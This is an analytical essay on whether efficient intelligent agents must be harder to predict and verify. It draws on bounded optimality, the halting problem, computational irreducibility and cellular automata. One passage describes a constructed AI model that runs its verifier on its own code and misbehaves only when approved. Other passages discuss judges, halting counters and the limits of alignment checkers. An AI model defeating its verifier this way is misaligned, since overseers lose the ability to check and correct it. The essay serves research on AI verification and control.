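# Is there a tradeoff between computational efficiency and verifiable predictability in intelligent systems?

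## What the question asks

Anything that acts in the world, whether an animal, a robot or a trading program, has to choose what to do with limited time, memory and energy. The less of these it uses to get a result of a given quality, the more computationally efficient it is. It is verifiably predictable to the extent that other people can say in advance how it will behave and support this with evidence that a third party can check. Engineers would like both, but some writers hold that systems beyond a certain level of ability cannot have both, and that every assurance about such a system's behaviour reduces its performance.

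The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram argued in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023) that the more deeply people use computation, the less they can predict about the result. He also denied that anyone could prove a theorem guaranteeing that an AI will never do something "crazy", on any realistic definition of the word. In an interview with the American magazine Reason, *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI* (2024), he said that people can constrain an AI until it does only what they can predict, but then "it can't do very much".

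*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) goes further and calls the tradeoff between an agent's ability to predict outcomes and its freedom of action "not a design choice but a physical constraint". It bases this on the share of total information that observations, actions and outcomes have in common, which is at most one half in a classical system and lower when the system has agency. This share measures how closely an agent is coupled to its surroundings. It doesn't measure how much computation the agent uses or how well an outsider can predict it, so the result is at best related to the claim examined here.

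In its strongest form, the claim is that among equally competent agents, those that use less computation are harder to predict with checkable evidence. The comparison holds competence equal because a grandmaster is harder to predict than a beginner, and that difference has no bearing on efficiency. The intuition behind the claim is that a wasteful program does extra work, such as repeating steps and producing tidy intermediate results, which helps an observer follow what it is doing. If that work is removed to save computation, the observer has less evidence to use.

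### Efficiency and four kinds of predictability

Efficiency can be measured in time (steps or seconds), memory (the storage in use at once), energy (joules) or data (the number of examples a learner needs before it performs well). A program that looks up stored answers saves time but uses more memory, and a trained network may need little computation for each decision after training that required an enormous amount. A bounded agent, meaning one that must choose its actions with limited time, memory or energy, can therefore be efficient by one measure and inefficient by another, so any test of the claimed tradeoff has to specify which measure it uses.

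Predictability needs more care. Suppose an amateur has written a chess program that plays better than its author. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that this was possible in checkers, where a computer could learn to outplay the person who programmed it within 8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time.

Exact predictability means that someone else can say in advance which action the agent will take. Here the author would have to name the program's next move, and she would often fail. Even weak human players' moves are hard to predict exactly. Maia is an engine designed to predict the moves of amateurs. According to Yosha Chess' *Oracle*, it predicts their moves correctly about 52% of the time.

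Outcome predictability is the ability to predict what result an agent will bring about without knowing what actions it will take. For example, the author can predict that she will lose to the agent.

A bound on behaviour is a statement that the agent will never do anything outside a stated set. For example, a bound on a game-playing program might state that it will only make legal moves. If the program first lists the legal moves and then picks one from the list, its author can establish the bound by examining only the listing routine, because the bound holds whichever move the program picks.

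Statistical predictability means being able to say how often the agent will do something over many cases. If the program wins 800 of 1,000 games against opponents drawn at random from a fixed pool, its win rate against that pool is 80%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points. The same approach works for single moves. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) describes a model that gives every legal move a probability, using only the values that strong engines assign to the moves and a profile of the player's skill. Such a model can be wrong about a particular move and still get the proportions right over many moves.

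Let *f*(*h*) be the action the agent takes after a history *h* of observations. An exact prediction gives *f*(*h*) before the agent acts. A bound is a claim that *f*(*h*) lies in a permitted set *S*(*h*) for every *h*. A statistical prediction gives the probability that *f*(*h*) falls in some set when *h* comes from a stated distribution. An outcome prediction concerns the state of the world that the actions lead to, such as a won position, and need not specify *f*(*h*).

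Any of these becomes a verifiable prediction once it comes with evidence that someone else can check. The record of the 1,000 games is such evidence, and so is a proof about the listing routine, but the author's confidence is not. For the next move, the obvious evidence is a second run of the program from the same position with the same settings. Anyone with the code can do this, but it takes as much computation as the original run.

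### Vinge's principle

*Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a former reference site on mathematics and AI alignment, states that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in a domain too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, would move next could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Another Arbital article, *Vingean uncertainty*, opens with the novelist Vernor Vinge's attempt to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

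Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presented this as a proof by contradiction about a superintelligence, which he defined as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, contrary to the definition. The proof does not cover a person who has a second computer, and Arbital restricts the principle to prediction "without machine aid". A reader's comment under the same entry points out that one could in principle work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper, though it would take an unfeasible amount of time. On this view, the weaker player lacks computation. Yampolskiy accepts that people can make statistical forecasts and can often foresee outcomes, but he concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". The proof does not support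 this conclusion because it concerns only exact prediction, and behaviour can be bounded without it, as when a programmer who cannot predict any of a chess program's moves proves that they will all be legal.

*Expected Creative Surprises*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), uses a thought experiment to explain why outcomes can be easier to predict than actions. Yudkowsky imagines writing down, for any chess position, his own probabilities for Kasparov's next move. A computer then plays by drawing moves at random with exactly those probabilities. On every turn, his forecast is the same for both players, but he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. An unlikely move from the computer is probably a blunder, whereas an unlikely move from Kasparov probably has a reason that Yudkowsky missed. To forecast the result, Yudkowsky can use his knowledge that Kasparov is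 trying to win and is good at it, which the move probabilities don't contain. But in a simple, closed game such as noughts and crosses, the observer may already know the best play, and then even a perfect player's moves would be unsurprising.

Vinge's principle does not support the tradeoff claim, because the principle concerns a gap in competence and the claim holds competence fixed. Two chess programs might be equally strong, though one needs a second per move and the other an hour. Their author cannot foresee the moves of either, and the principle gives no reason to think that the faster program's moves are harder to foresee.

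### Bounded optimality

Comparing agents by what they achieve with given resources requires a standard of success that takes the resources into account. The classical standard does not. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and since working out that action takes time, no such agent exists outside trivial settings. A program that does eventually find the right chess move may need 10<sup>50</sup> times too long, as Russell and Subramanian observed in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They proposed to judge programs instead of actions. Let *M* be a machine, *L<sub>M</sub>* the set of all programs that can run on it, and *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) the expected utility that program *l* achieves on *M* over a range of environments **E**. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

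*l*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>*l* ∈ *L<sub>M</sub>*</sub> *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**),

that is, whichever program does best on that machine. Such a program always exists. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has about 67 million bits to fill, so the number of possible programs is 2 to the power of 67 million: absurdly large, but finite. At least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess.

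One of their examples shows that the best program depends on when the agent must act. An agent has three decision rules, with qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If it must act after exactly 10 seconds, it should run only the slowest rule. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, the slowest rule alone has an expected value of 0.21, because the deadline usually arrives before the rule has finished. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule has an expected value of 0.25.

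The definition neither rewards nor penalises readability. Utility depends only on what happens in the world, so a tangled program and a clear one with the same effects score the same. Russell and Subramanian expected the details of optimal designs to be "rather arcane" and expected learning to play a large part in discovering them. They agreed with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating". But an optimal program can also be readable. In the example just given, it is a list of two rules that anyone can follow, though each rule may itself be a black box.

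The tradeoff claim is partly true, and this framework shows which part. Suppose a designer considers only those programs in *L<sub>M</sub>* whose behaviour people can predict in some stated sense. The best program in a subset can never beat the best program in the whole set, so for a fixed measure of utility, the restriction either lowers the best achievable utility or leaves it unchanged. How much the tradeoff matters then depends on the size of the loss, which the definition does not specify.

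The framework is still in use. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites bounded optimality as a field that studies how to choose computations. It also contrasts work-bounded agents with AIXI, an ideal agent that weighs every computable environment and ignores how much computation its own thinking takes. An essay on the website Edge applies the standard to people and suggests that their apparent lapses of reason may be a sensible use of a limited brain.

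Boundedness can also directly increase an observer's uncertainty. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers when an outsider can rule out an action. If the agent exactly maximises expected utility, the outsider can rule out an action when some alternative is better under every model of the world that fits the data. If a bounded agent notices only differences in utility above a threshold *λ*, the alternative must be better by more than *λ*, so the outsider can rule out fewer actions as *λ* grows. This gives the claim some support for exact predictability, but an agent with a larger *λ* also makes worse choices, so the comparison again does not hold competence constant.

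### Some terms from complexity theory

Computer scientists measure running time by how it grows with the size *n* of the input. To sort a million items, a method whose time grows as *n* log *n* needs about 20 million steps, and one whose time grows as *n*² needs a trillion. Constant factors are ignored, so 3*n*² counts as the same growth as *n*². The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate, extra output that lets a simple checker confirm the answer in polynomial time. For example, a school timetable without clashes may be hard to find, but anyone can check one quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most specialists expect that some problems in NP are not in P, but no one has proved it.

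An algorithm's worst-case running time is the longest it takes on any input of a given size, while its typical or average running time depends on how often each input occurs. Predictability can also be worst-case or average. A bound on behaviour applies to every case, so a single exception refutes it. A win rate is an average over a stated distribution and can still hold when the system plays a few games badly.

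Russell and Subramanian applied the tolerance for constant factors to agents. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal in the worst case if there is a constant *k* such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program on a machine *k* times faster does at least as well as any other program on the original machine. A predictable program that runs three times slower than the best opaque one can therefore still be optimal in this sense. They also gave an example of a guarantee with a known computational overhead. Their universal program runs, one after another, the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on units of time. On a machine four times as fast, its answer at any interruption is at least as good as that of the program designed for that deadline.

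A randomized algorithm makes random choices as it runs, so nobody can predict its exact steps, but the probability that its answer is wrong can be bounded. A standard example is the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds's test of whether *C* is the product of two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B*. The schoolbook method multiplies *A* and *B*, which takes about *n*³ steps. Freivalds's test picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about *n*² steps. If *C* is the product, the two always agree. If it isn't, they agree with probability at most one half, so twenty independent trials will all miss the error with probability below one in a million.

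### Three sources of unpredictability

An agent may be hard to predict because its internal workings are partly random, because small differences have large effects, or because its computation is long. Wolfram made much the same distinction for natural systems in *Three Mechanisms for Randomness*, part of his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*.

A chess program may choose randomly between equally good moves. Recording the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices, lets anyone repeat the game. Randomness from a physical source, such as electrical noise, has no seed.

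The program becomes sensitive to small disturbances if it searches until its time runs out, because a delay of a few milliseconds can stop the search one step earlier and change the move. Wolfram describes this mechanism as a transcription of randomness already present in the starting conditions. If an initial error *δ* doubles every *T* seconds, it stays within a tolerance *Δ* for *T* log<sub>2</sub>(*Δ*/*δ*) seconds, so measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 10*T* seconds. In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) treats this limit as independent of the limits of formal proof, and argues that the two together mean an algorithmic agent cannot always verify how far ahead it can predict.

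A long computation can also make a system hard to predict, even without noise or imprecise measurement. The usual example is rule 30, which Wolfram discusses in *The Intrinsic Generation of Randomness*. It acts on a row of black and white cells. At each step a cell takes the colour of its left neighbour, or the opposite colour if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a pattern that seems random in many respects. The pattern is fully determined, and anyone can reproduce a million steps of it with about a trillion cell updates. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its later state much faster than by running it, though *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022) disputes that this guarantees unpredictability. Recording the seed or measuring more finely doesn't shorten the computation, so an observer must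 either run it or ask a less detailed question.

### What would count as evidence

The tradeoff claim requires a link between efficiency and at least one of these sources of unpredictability. Random choices might save time, for example, or tolerating noise might save energy. The best support would be a theorem that, for some task, every program with a stated kind of predictability needs more computing resources than the most efficient equally good program without it, and that the gap widens as the task grows. A constant gap would be weaker support, because a faster machine can make up for it. Measurements could also support the claim if, among equally competent systems, the more efficient ones turned out to be less predictable.

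The claim would be weakened by a general method for making efficient agents predictable with little or no extra computation, or by a system that is as capable and efficient as its rivals and also comes with checkable guarantees. One such system would refute the claim that the tradeoff must exist, but not the claim that it usually does. A single efficient but opaque program proves very little, because an equally efficient program that people can understand may exist but not have been found. Evidence about one kind of predictability also does not settle another. For example, a proof that nobody can foresee a game-playing program's next move does not show whether its moves will be legal, and an 80% win rate does not guarantee that it will win the next game.

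## Can an agent be predicted faster than it runs?

Running a copy of a deterministic agent reveals its next action but saves no computation. A better predictor would reach the answer in fewer steps. Several theorems limit what such a predictor can do, and writers who expect capable agents to be unpredictable rely heavily on these theorems.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In the 1930s the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) applied this to decisions. He numbered all the programs that answer yes-or-no questions and considered a function that gives program *d*'s answer to question *k*, or "fail" if *d* never answers. By Turing's argument, no program can compute this function for every *d* and *k*.

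Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No method can decide, for every program, whether the program has that property. For example, no checker can determine, for every agent, whether it will ever take some forbidden action. For any program *M* and input *i*, we can write an agent that runs *M* on *i* and then takes the forbidden action. The agent takes that action exactly if *M* stops, so such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

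*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how to construct, for any verifier, an AI model that the verifier misjudges. The model contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. The model then produces a bad output if the verifier approves it and behaves well if the verifier rejects it, so the verdict is wrong either way.

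These proofs assume unlimited time and memory. A real computer with *m* bits of memory has only 2<sup>*m*</sup> states, so in principle a much larger computer could check them all. For any ordinary value of *m*, though, this would take far too long. An agent that must act by a deadline also avoids the halting problem, because an observer can count no answer by the deadline as a "no". The main question for a bounded agent is therefore how long the prediction takes.

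### An agent that does the opposite

This question can be answered using the time hierarchy theorem, which the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 in the paper that gave the field of computational complexity its name (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, *Richard Stearns (1936-2026)*). The theorem shows that programs with enough extra time can solve problems that no program can solve without it. Lloyd used the same proof to study prediction.

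Suppose every agent has a limit of *T* steps, and silence counts as "no". Someone offers a predictor *P* that is supposed to give any agent's answer to any question in fewer than *T* steps. An opponent then builds a contrary agent *C*, which works as follows:

1. *C* receives the description of an agent as its question.
2. *C* copies the description and uses *P* to predict what that agent would answer when given its own description.
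3. *C* gives the opposite answer.

The opponent now gives *C* its own description. *C* runs *P* to predict its own answer and then gives the opposite answer, so *P*'s prediction is wrong.

The argument works only if *C* finishes in time. *C* needs as many steps as *P*, plus some to copy the description and reverse the answer. Suppose the limit is 1,000,000 steps, *P* takes 900,000, and the extra work takes 10,000. *C* then answers after 910,000 steps, and *P* is wrong. But if *P* takes 1,100,000 steps, *C* runs out of time, which counts as "no", and *P* can correctly predict "no". Apart from the small overhead, a predictor that is right about every agent must therefore sometimes take longer than the agent takes to decide. Lloyd draws this conclusion and adds that it also applies to an agent predicting itself.

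The limit is nearly exact, because a general predictor can simulate the agent, and on a standard model of a computer this multiplies the running time by only a logarithmic factor. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives an example of the time hierarchy theorem in which some problems can be solved in time proportional to *n*² log² *n* but not in time proportional to *n*². Unlike most claims that a problem is hard, the theorem does not depend on a conjecture such as P ≠ NP, so no future algorithm can overturn it.

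However, the theorem measures time in steps rather than seconds, so an observer whose computer is ten times faster can run the agent's program and get the answer early. *C* cannot prevent this because its computer is too slow to repeat the observer's calculation before the deadline. *C* also needs a copy of the predictor, so an observer can defeat *C* by keeping the predictor secret.

Lloyd sometimes claims more than he proved. He writes that predicting people's decisions takes "on average" at least as much computation as the people themselves do, but his proof shows only that each fast predictor fails in at least one case. His own appendix describes a decision that was easy to predict. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he used to study the menu for a long time and then always order the same dish, and his wife knew all along which dish it would be.

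### How efficiency affects prediction

If an agent already runs the fastest possible program for its task, no predictor can always find its action in fewer steps, because that predictor would itself be a faster program for the task. This simpler argument connects efficiency with unpredictability, which the theorem does not do by itself because the contrary agent need not be efficient.

*Setting the Demons Loose* has a convenient example, in which three programs calculate the size of a colony of bacteria that doubles every generation. One program adds the new bacteria one at a time, which takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 additions for *n* generations. Another doubles the total *n* times. For 20 generations, the slow program needs 1,048,575 additions and the faster one needs 20 doublings, so an observer who knows the doubling method can predict the slow program's answer long before it finishes. If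 the owner of the slow program switches to doubling, the observer loses most of this advantage. (A third method, repeated squaring, is faster still.)

For exact predictability, the tradeoff claim is true in a limited sense. Both programs give the same answers, so they are equally competent, but removing the waste removes the head start an observer could get with a given computer. It also greatly reduces the computation needed to predict the agent, because the observer can run the efficient program in 20 steps.

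### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram believes that many systems, not only specially built programs, lack shortcuts for predicting their behaviour. His Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that nearly every system whose behaviour is not obviously simple can perform computations as sophisticated as any other system's. If so, an observer's brain or computer would have no general advantage over the system it predicts, so most such systems would be computationally irreducible.

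In his 2023 essay, Wolfram applied this idea to AI, arguing that the only systematic way to avoid surprises is to make an AI computationally reducible, and that such an AI "can't make use of the full power of computation". But he holds that every irreducible system has "pockets" of reducibility, meaning features that people can predict. He thinks a neural network that passes its data through once, from input to output, computes too shallowly to be irreducible. He expected that even ChatGPT, which feeds its own text back into itself, mostly did shallow computation in practice. If so, a system can write a passable essay without the full power of computation, though this applies less to later models that work through long chains of text before answering.

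In a later essay, *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram describes a tradeoff between a program's computational effectiveness and its tendency to have bugs. He examined small Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on a tape. One of them seems to add 1 to its input but turns 7 into 9. A slightly larger machine gives the right answer for every number up to 62 but turns 63 into 72, so testing it on the first sixty numbers would not reveal the bug. Wolfram argues that there is no reason to run a program whose behaviour we can completely foresee, so he expects useful programs to be full of irreducibility.

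This argument omits the difference between predicting behaviour exactly and proving a bound on it. People run a sorting program because they don't know what the sorted list will be, but they can prove in advance that it will be in order. Wolfram's essay includes similar cases. One of his programs doubles the length of a block of *n* cells in about 9*n* steps, with fluctuations that look random, and he argues that it always ends with the right length. He also proved by induction that some of the smallest Turing machines add 1 correctly to every number.

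Zwirn and Delahaye formally defined irreducibility, which Wolfram had not done. Let *E<sub>n</sub>* be the state of a process after *n* steps, and let *T*(*n*) be the time that the most efficient step-by-step simulation needs to reach it. A program that computes *E<sub>n</sub>* for every *n* approximates the simulation if, while computing *E<sub>n</sub>*, it writes down data *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*n*−1</sub> in order, and one fixed procedure can turn each *r<sub>i</sub>* into *E<sub>i</sub>* in a time that becomes negligible compared with *T*(*i*)/*i*, the average time per step. The process is computationally irreducible if every program that computes all its states approximates the simulation.

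They proved that no program can then beat the simulation by more than a constant factor. Any program that computes the states becomes a full simulation if it pauses at each *r<sub>i</sub>* to write out *E<sub>i</sub>*. With the pauses, it cannot be substantially faster than the best simulation. The pauses add negligible total time compared with *T*(*n*), so the original program cannot be substantially faster either.

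Finding a process that meets the definition is difficult. Zwirn and Delahaye left open whether any of the explicit candidates they listed does, including rule 30 and the calculation of the *n*th prime number. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, add that it is unclear how many functions qualify. The definition also ignores constant factors, so it allows a predictor that is a thousand times faster than the process. *Setting the Demons Loose* concludes that irreducibility rules out only prediction that covers all cases, extends over unlimited time or has perfect precision, and that no science predicts to that standard.

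### A shortcut for rule 90 but not for rule 110

Rule 30 is one of 256 elementary cellular automata, in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Some of the others have large shortcuts. Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. After 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps, a cell is therefore black if exactly one of the two cells 2<sup>*m*</sup> places to its left and right was black at the start. This lets an observer jump ahead by any power of two, and because one million is the sum of seven powers of two, seven passes along the row replace a million steps. According to Zwirn and Delahaye, calculating the *n*th row directly from a single black cell takes time proportional to *n*, compared with *n*² for simulation.

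No comparable shortcut is known for rule 110. In this automaton, a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black (Cook, 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). With a suitable starting row, it can imitate any Turing machine. Researchers first assumed that this took exponential time, but Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that polynomial time is enough. Predicting *t* steps of rule 110 is therefore P-complete, according to the survey *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011).

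A P-complete problem is a problem in P into which every other problem in P can be translated with little computation. If rule 110 could be predicted in a time that grows only as a power of log *t*, using a number of parallel processors polynomial in *t*, then every problem in P would allow the same kind of speed-up. The problems that allow it form the class NC. Most complexity theorists believe that P is larger than NC, but unlike the time hierarchy theorem, this is unproved.

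P-completeness does not rule out smaller shortcuts. Direct simulation of *t* steps takes about *t*² cell updates on one processor, and a method that takes *t*<sup>1.5</sup> could still exist. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) constructs automata that take *n<sup>k</sup>* steps to imitate *n* steps of a Turing machine. Predicting them is P-complete, but when the starting row encodes such a machine, an observer can avoid most of the work by running the machine directly. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* gives a stronger limit for simulated gases on a grid. Even on parallel hardware, the prediction time must grow at least about as fast as the square root of *t*, unless another unproved conjecture is false. This limit would still allow prediction in far fewer than *t* steps.

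P-completeness also concerns the worst case. Under rule 110, a row of white cells stays white forever, so its later cells can be predicted without simulating each step. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore goes too far when it infers that finding a later cell requires simulating every step "without shortcuts" because rule 110 can imitate any computer. The deliberately slow automata show that the ability to imitate any computer does not imply this.

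Whether a shortcut exists can depend on how the parts of a system are connected. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) studies a majority rule under which a cell that has changed never changes back. Prediction is in NC when the rule acts on a single row, but P-complete when it acts in a particular two-dimensional arrangement. So even if an engineer can predict each component of an agent, the assembled agent may still be hard to predict.

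### From all agents to one agent

The theorems show that every sufficiently fast predictor is wrong about some agent, but not that any particular agent is unpredictable. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* goes further, arguing from the work of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel that any sufficiently powerful AI will be irreducible and unpredictable. But a computer that can run every program may only ever run a simple one. The chip in a heating system might be able to imitate any Turing machine, given enough memory, and still do nothing but switch on the furnace when the room is cold. Lloyd himself counts a thermostat as fully predictable.

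For a single yes-or-no decision, a fast and correct predictor always exists, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" will be right. Limits on prediction time therefore make sense only for an unlimited collection of cases, as Zwirn and Delahaye point out. For a single decision, the observer still has to know which program is right and have evidence that would convince someone else.

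It is possible to build one agent that no fast predictor can handle. The agent goes through all the fast predictors in turn and contradicts each of them on some input. Every fast predictor is then wrong about this agent infinitely often, because a finite number of errors could be corrected with a list. But the agent exists only to defeat predictors, and the theorem gives no reason to think that a chess program or the controller of a car resembles it. A predictor that is wrong infinitely often may also be right 99.9% of the time. Lloyd notes that when errors are allowed, better algorithms can reach lower and lower failure rates. (A theorem by the computer scientist Shane Legg concerns how complex a general predictor must be, not how long it takes.)

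Contrary agents have realistic counterparts. A penalty taker who knows which way the goalkeeper will dive shoots the other way, and a trading program that can run a competitor's model of it may profit by doing something other than what the model predicts. These agents have access to the predictor and a reason to defeat it, but most agents lack at least one of the two.

### Predicting less than the exact state

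An observer who does not need every detail can sometimes predict an irreducible process. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this on all 256 elementary automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks of *N*, ran the automaton *N* steps at a time, and gave each block a label that discarded some of its detail. The method succeeds if a block's next label depends only on its current label and those of its two neighbours. The labels then form a new automaton, which an observer can run without knowing the blocks' contents.

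Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and labelled a block black only if all three cells were black. The labels then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black. A run of black blocks therefore loses one block at each end at every step, so its length determines when it disappears. They found a coarser description of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules, though some of the coarser automata were as complicated as the originals.

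Israeli and Goldenfeld give a bound on the behaviour of rule 110. The starting row can contain the sequence white, black, white, black, white, but rule 110 never produces it, so an observer can rule it out at every later step without running the automaton. They call this prediction trivial, but it holds for a process they consider irreducible. They also describe an automaton in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128, so the digits are easy to predict even if the letters are hard to predict. An engineer could use the same structure in a vehicle by making its speed limiter independent of its route planner.

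The method failed for 16 rules, including rule 30, and Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether more computing power would have helped. In *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) thought that coarse descriptions reveal little about rule 30. Coarse prediction therefore depends on finding a suitable feature that also matters to the observer.

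Another approach is to assign probabilities to the results of computations before they finish. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that does this for every statement in a formal language, including statements about what a slow program will output. The paper treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The algorithm sets its prices so that no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

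This condition forces the algorithm to learn patterns. Suppose an agent's decisions each take a year to compute, and every third one is "no". If the algorithm kept giving every third decision a 50% chance of being "yes", a trader who had noticed the pattern could keep selling it overpriced "yes" shares. The algorithm must eventually lower that probability, often long before it could compute the decisions. If the decisions look random to every polynomial-time method but are "yes" 70% of the time, the algorithm learns to assign each a 70% chance of being "yes".

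Logical induction therefore gives statistical predictions when exact prediction would take too long. This does not contradict the time hierarchy theorem, because 50% is a reasonable forecast for an agent that does the opposite of whatever the forecaster considers more likely. But the guarantees of logical induction hold only in the long run. They don't limit how many mistakes the algorithm makes before it learns a pattern, so they offer little assurance about an agent's first hundred decisions.

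### Restricting agents to a provable class

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but a designer can build only programs that are easy to check. Melo and colleagues propose starting with a finite set of components and operations that are proven to have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This still allows infinitely many agents, each with a proof that it has the property. The published version of their work, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), concludes that a system's architecture should guarantee alignment, rather than developers adding it afterwards.

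Their simplest design works even with an opaque model, provided the model always stops. A separate program, the judge, checks each output before the system releases it. If the judge rejects the output, the system substitutes a safe default, so the bound holds whatever the model produces. The judge adds running time, and it may reject useful outputs. In a chess program, checking whether a move is legal takes almost no time compared with searching for a good one, and the check never rejects a usable move. For a more demanding property, the judge could take longer to run than the model.

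Melo and colleagues also require every agent to reach a final state within a limited number of steps. A language model that produces one output always stops, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly might not, so they add a counter that eventually shuts it down. They accept that this limits what the agent can do over long periods. They also claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, but this requires a limit on input size as well. Consider an agent that, given an input of length *n*, runs some program for *n* steps and takes a forbidden action only if the program has stopped by then. This agent always halts, but deciding whether it will ever take that action is as hard as the halting problem. If inputs are limited to *L* bits, a checker could try them all, but there are more than 2<sup>*L*</sup>, which makes this impractical for all but the smallest systems. Specialised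 methods for verifying neural networks try to avoid such an exhaustive search.

Yampolskiy reads the theorems more pessimistically. He cites Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility to support his view that perfectly safe AI is impossible, although he also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld and expects future research to identify which features of AI are predictable. The theorems do not show that every capable AI is outside the provable class, but his concern is partly justified for systems that developers train instead of assembling from proved parts. Training searches a huge space of programs for one that performs well, and it does not favour programs whose behaviour is easy to prove unless developers add a constraint.

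A judge can compensate for this only when the output itself shows whether it is acceptable. For example, the judge can easily enforce a rule that a trading program never places an order above $1 million. A rule that the program never causes a market crash would be much harder to enforce, because the effect of an order depends on how other traders respond, and the judge would have to predict their responses too.

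## Does broad competence rule out certainty?

Slowing down a trading program would not make it easier to guarantee that it never causes a market crash. Several writers think that an agent able to handle many kinds of situations must sometimes surprise people or make mistakes, however much computation it uses. If they are right, even an inefficient agent would have to give up certainty once it became general enough.

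### Broad predictors are long programs

An agent that acts in unfamiliar surroundings has to predict them. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked how simple a program can be and still predict well in general. He measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (*K*), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because any program that prints them must contain nearly the whole list. Switching programming languages changes these values by at most a fixed amount.

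Legg considered endless sequences of zeros and ones that some program can produce. A predictor reads the bits so far and guesses the next one, with no limit on computing time. It learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Legg proved that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*.

The proof resembles the one about the contrary agent. It uses a sequence *ω* in which each bit is the opposite of what *p* predicts from the bits before it, so *p* is wrong every time. A program that writes *ω* needs only a copy of *p* and a few instructions for flipping bits, so *K*(*ω*) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *c*, where *c* is the same for every predictor. If *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, then *K*(*ω*) is greater than *n*, because *p* doesn't learn *ω*. Therefore *K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*. If *n* is 10,000 and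 *c* is 100, the predictor needs more than 9,900 bits.

A predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits is enough. Legg's predictor has a number *h* built in, which is how many programs of up to *n* bits produce endless sequences. To predict the bit after the first *k*, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side until *h* of them have produced *k* + 1 bits each. It then outputs the next bit from one of those *h* programs whose output matches the first *k* bits. Almost all the predictor's length comes from storing *h*, since its instructions are short.

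A long program can be predictable. A program that repeats a random million-bit string forever must be about a million bits long, but an observer who has seen the string once and knows that it repeats can predict every later bit. Legg notes that one short predictor learns all sequences of this kind. Rule 30, by contrast, fits on one line but has no known shortcut. Wiles, in *Kolmogorov Complexity vs. Computational Irreducibility*, likewise distinguishes limits on shortening a description (Kolmogorov complexity) from limits on speeding up a process (irreducibility).

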